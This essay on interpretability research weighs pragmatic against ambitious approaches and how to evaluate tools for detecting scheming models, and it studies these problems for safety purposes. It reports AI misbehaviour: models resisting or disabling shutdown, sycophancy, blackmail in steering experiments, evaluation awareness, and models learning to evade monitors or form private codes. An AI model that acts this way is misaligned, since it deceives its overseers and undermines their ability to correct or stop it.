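Gao's first argument for understanding is that some hypotheses about a model predict the same behaviour. One model may share its developers' goals, while another is scheming, pretending to share them until it can safely stop. If the scheming model recognises every test, both will pass. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message is a small and possibly misleading clue. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which displays the program's internal state, often finds several wrong assumptions at once.

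In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, Marks argues that ordinary machine learning is very good at fixing faults people can observe, because developers can score the outputs and train the fault away. Marks therefore expects interpretability to do worse on problems like sycophancy, and looks for problems where developers lack the data or cannot judge the outputs. One example is telling an aligned model from a scheming one when both behave identically on every available input. The scheming model considers whether it is being tested, and changing its belief about that would change its behavior. This gives interpretability tools an internal difference to detect, and researchers can measure how often they detect it.

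Marks offers the 2025 auditing game as a proof of concept. Researchers used interpretability tools to show that the model's habits were connected, because a representation of reward-model biases was influencing them. Marks adds that some behavioural methods also worked well in that game.

Behaviour can be ambiguous, which is a good reason to look inside a model, but this does not settle how to judge the tools for doing so. A practical task can reward the distinction that Gao cares about. But researchers know the right answer only for models they have built themselves, and a tool's success on those models is a poor guide to its success on others. In CHIVE, tools that had helped in auditing games did not help anyone predict the causes of natural behaviours. For a model that nobody has tampered with, the best evidence of why it behaves as it does would come from intervening on it, which is a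 test of faithfulness.

### Knowledge that outlasts today's models

Gao also expects understanding to last longer than other kinds of success. A developer who does not know why a safety method works is like someone who fixes software by toggling settings until the fault goes away and cannot tell which change will bring it back. Understanding the mechanism gives developers a better chance of keeping the method working, or at least of noticing before it fails. A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay gives a plausible example. Writing the first words of a model's reply works well today for extracting its secrets, perhaps only because current models do not check for it.

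In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) wants interpretability researchers to leave time for questions like what thinking is, even if the answers have no practical use. The essay's historical example is Galileo, who built a better telescope in 1609 with glass from Venetian makers of spectacle lenses. The Venetian senators doubled his salary because the telescope could spot ships fifty miles away. He then pointed it at the sky and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he was already absorbed in the debate about whether the Earth moves, and Bau revised the essay to say so. The revised story supports a narrower lesson, that research doesn't need an application but does need a question that an observation could answer.

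Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They still expect the field to do too much, because most researchers enjoy it.

Others reply that full understanding may be unattainable. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that a capable model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require checking that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. If the aim is only to make answers more robust than before, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible but defends pursuing it as a big bet with a big payoff. Potts is more hopeful, because a network is a closed, deterministic system that people designed, and biologists keep studying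 harder systems.

The argument that knowledge of mechanisms carries over to new models is plausible, but it has had little direct testing. Circuit-finding methods and causal tracing have given uneven results across models, but those results are more about the methods than the mechanisms.

### Metrics on which every method scores zero

If Google DeepMind is right that faithfulness scores give poor feedback, people doing ambitious research can't tell whether they are making progress. Gao answers that strict scores give plenty of feedback. One strict test replaces a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its written explanation, then checks whether the model still performs well. Another applies causal scrubbing, or something better, to a whole circuit. Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can devise, so researchers use weaker tests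 and make progress by moving to stronger ones.

Gao gives an example of such progress. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. The sparse models that OpenAI trained in 2025 perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their circuits passed a slightly harder ablation test. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI built these models to be readable. Gao also argues that few people want to publish results from a stricter test, because those results look less impressive than older ones.

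If every method scores zero on a test, the test shows that the work is unfinished but cannot rank the methods, so researchers have to get everyday feedback from weaker tests. Those tests have flaws. The same circuit scored below 0% or above 100% depending on the ablation, and pruning found circuits for a nonsense task that the model had never learned. Gao expects researchers to keep finding such flaws and considers this normal for a healthy field.

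Disagreement about faithfulness itself is harder to resolve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls faithfulness the "non-negotiable scientific requirement", although it also asks that explanations be readable and hold beyond a few examples. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that this requirement is incomplete. The paper restates in one formal scheme a range of faithfulness tests for explanations of single outputs, and finds substantive differences between them. People who agree that an explanation should represent the model accurately therefore still have to choose between tests. The paper says that this choice needs a justification, which may depend on what the explanation is for and which institution will use it. If so, evaluators cannot put faithfulness first without considering the explanation's purpose.

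### Do baselines and proxies crowd out understanding?

Critics of the pragmatic turn worry about using one score to decide which projects survive. Working with a model's internals takes extra time and compute that prompting doesn't need. If reviewers then compare the result with prompting, the surviving projects will be the ones that beat prompting, whether or not anybody learned how the model works. A real discovery about the model may not beat any baseline.

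Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a new method should beat baselines, but a claim to understand something only has to make a surprising prediction that turns out to be true. In one project, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders its approach. The researchers guessed that the base model could already do this but didn't do it at the right times. They had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The result is a task score that also tests an explanation of what the training taught.

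*Pando* (2026) builds a similar idea into a benchmark. It scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions of a model's behaviour on new inputs, compared with methods that use only inputs and outputs. It also controls whether the model has learned to explain itself truthfully, falsely or not at all, so that a tool gets no credit for information that someone could get by simply asking the model.

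Tests of understanding are still proxies, and people can game them. Google DeepMind concedes this and cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A lie detector that only notices when a model openly plans to lie could score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that hides its plan. The team also criticises the 2025 auditing game, one of its favourite examples. The investigators' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could win with a clever search that might fail on a real hidden goal.

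Jack Lindsey, who led the work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds tasks useful as a final check but is wary of relying on them during research. That work shows how optimising for a proxy can make it unreliable. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. If the researchers had searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, they might have found one that causes blackmail directly, the confounder Google DeepMind warned about.

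Google DeepMind recommends continuing to ask how the proxy could diverge from the goal, testing on different data, and replacing the proxy when necessary. Faithfulness scores need the same care, since researchers can optimise for them too. For example, a sufficiently flexible mapping passed interchange tests on networks with random weights. A tool can also lose its value under either criterion if developers train a model against the tool's output, because the model may learn to evade the tool while keeping the behaviour.

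### Training assistants on checkable questions

Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, thinks each camp is half right. Pragmatic researchers stay close to what models do but tend to neglect how networks build complicated computations from simpler ones. Ambitious researchers take that structure seriously, but their approach is indirect and perhaps impossible.

Steinhardt instead proposes training an AI assistant to understand another model. Developers would choose questions that are easy to check but hard to answer without knowing something about the model's internals. For example, the assistant might have to predict the effect of changing an activation, or identify which neurons to disable to stop a behaviour. It would train on a huge number of these questions, and developers would design it so that people could extract what it had learned.

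Steinhardt's example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. An encoder network reduces the model's activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder network predicts the model's output from that list alone. The system can train on any web text, and the developers then fine-tune it to answer users' questions. People can inspect the list to see what an answer was based on. Steinhardt expects that with enough data, the system would come close to a complete understanding of the model, as the ambitious camp wants, while giving answers that people can often check.

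The proposal assumes that skill at checkable questions carries over to questions that nobody can check. There is some reason to doubt this, since activation verbalisers, which are trained similarly, often guess or invent details. An encoder and decoder trained together could develop a private code for the list of concepts, as the two halves of Dingeto's small autoencoders did with their descriptions. Steinhardt also suggests rewarding an assistant for making claims that humans can test, or replacing the decoder with a human. Either would make private codes less useful, but only for claims that somebody can test.

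### What each use requires

Developers use interpretability tools for several different jobs, and in some of them people can check the result without trusting the tool.

Monitoring is the easiest safety task to check. A monitor flags dangerous requests or actions while a model runs, and developers can measure its misses and false alarms on labelled examples, so the task score should come first. Google DeepMind, in a companion essay on the uses of interpretability, recommends probes as a first layer because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. A slower, more accurate check can examine whatever the probe flags. Whether the model itself uses the probe's direction matters only if it affects how long the probe will keep working. Developers can test that more directly by trying the probe on new kinds of data. Marks does not count a probe as interpretability if it is used only as a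 classifier.

Task scores are less reliable when nobody can label the examples. To test a lie detector, researchers need statements the model believes to be false, but they may have no independent way of knowing what it believes. A high score then shows only that the detector catches the lies researchers could recognise.

When developers use a tool to search for unknown problems, most of its suggestions will be wrong, which is acceptable if they are quick to check. A tool that produces nineteen false leads for every real problem could still be worth using if each false lead takes an hour to dismiss and nobody would otherwise have noticed the problem. The best measure here is therefore also practical, namely how many real problems an investigator confirms in a given time with and without the tool. False statements from the tool matter mainly because they waste time. The test should use problems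 that nobody planted and include a strong baseline, such as having language models read transcripts. Google DeepMind used this method on transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training and found signs of evaluation awareness and apparent frustration, including a remark that the model's trust in reality was fading.

Fixing the cause of a problem requires less understanding when the problem is visible in the model's behaviour, because developers can try a remedy and see whether it works. Potts points to GPT-4o's extreme sycophancy in 2025 as an example. As far as the public knows, people detected it from the model's outputs and corrected it with better training and a new system prompt, without finding a circuit responsible for it.

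Google DeepMind took a similar approach when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it could not both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. But the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

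Other faults don't show up in the available data. Marks imagines a set of chest X-rays in which every case of pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy patient from another. A classifier could get a perfect score by recognising the hospital. To discover this without new X-rays, developers need causal evidence of what the classifier relies on, so faithfulness has to come first. Lee and colleagues likewise list finding root causes as one way interpretability could help evaluation, if people could trust it.

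The evidence need only cover the part of the mechanism that developers want to change. Marks gives an example from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts to behave badly in general. Researchers suppressed unwanted concepts in the activations during training, without needing a complete account of the model. The resulting models still wrote insecure code but were up to ten times less misaligned. Developers should still test the repair itself, because knowing where a model stores information is a poor guide to where to edit it.

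Assurance that a model has no hidden goal is the most demanding use. A clean audit is reassuring only if the audit would probably have found a hidden goal. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and their audit finds such goals with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing,

remaining risk = 0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9)

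If *d* is 60%, about what the best tools averaged in AuditBench, the risk falls from 10% to 4.3%. If *d* is 30%, roughly the best tool's rate on the models trained on transcripts, the risk falls only to 7.2%. The audit would have to find 99% of hidden goals to reduce the risk to about 0.1%. Nobody knows what *d* is for a goal that arose on its own in a model able to conceal it.

A faithful explanation could in principle provide better assurance, because it would describe the model in question rather than depend on an audit's record with other models. But it would also have to be complete. Barez and colleagues treat completeness, or how much of the behaviour the identified components account for, as a separate standard. An explanation could be right about every component it includes and still omit one that activates only on one input in a million. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying the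 absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models with public weights.

Google DeepMind therefore aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Its researchers want to establish whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused, which requires good evidence about one incident rather than a complete account of the model. Potts imagines having a job that depends on judging a model's risks correctly. For now, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave, but would also invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working. Anthropic's tests stopped working with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025.
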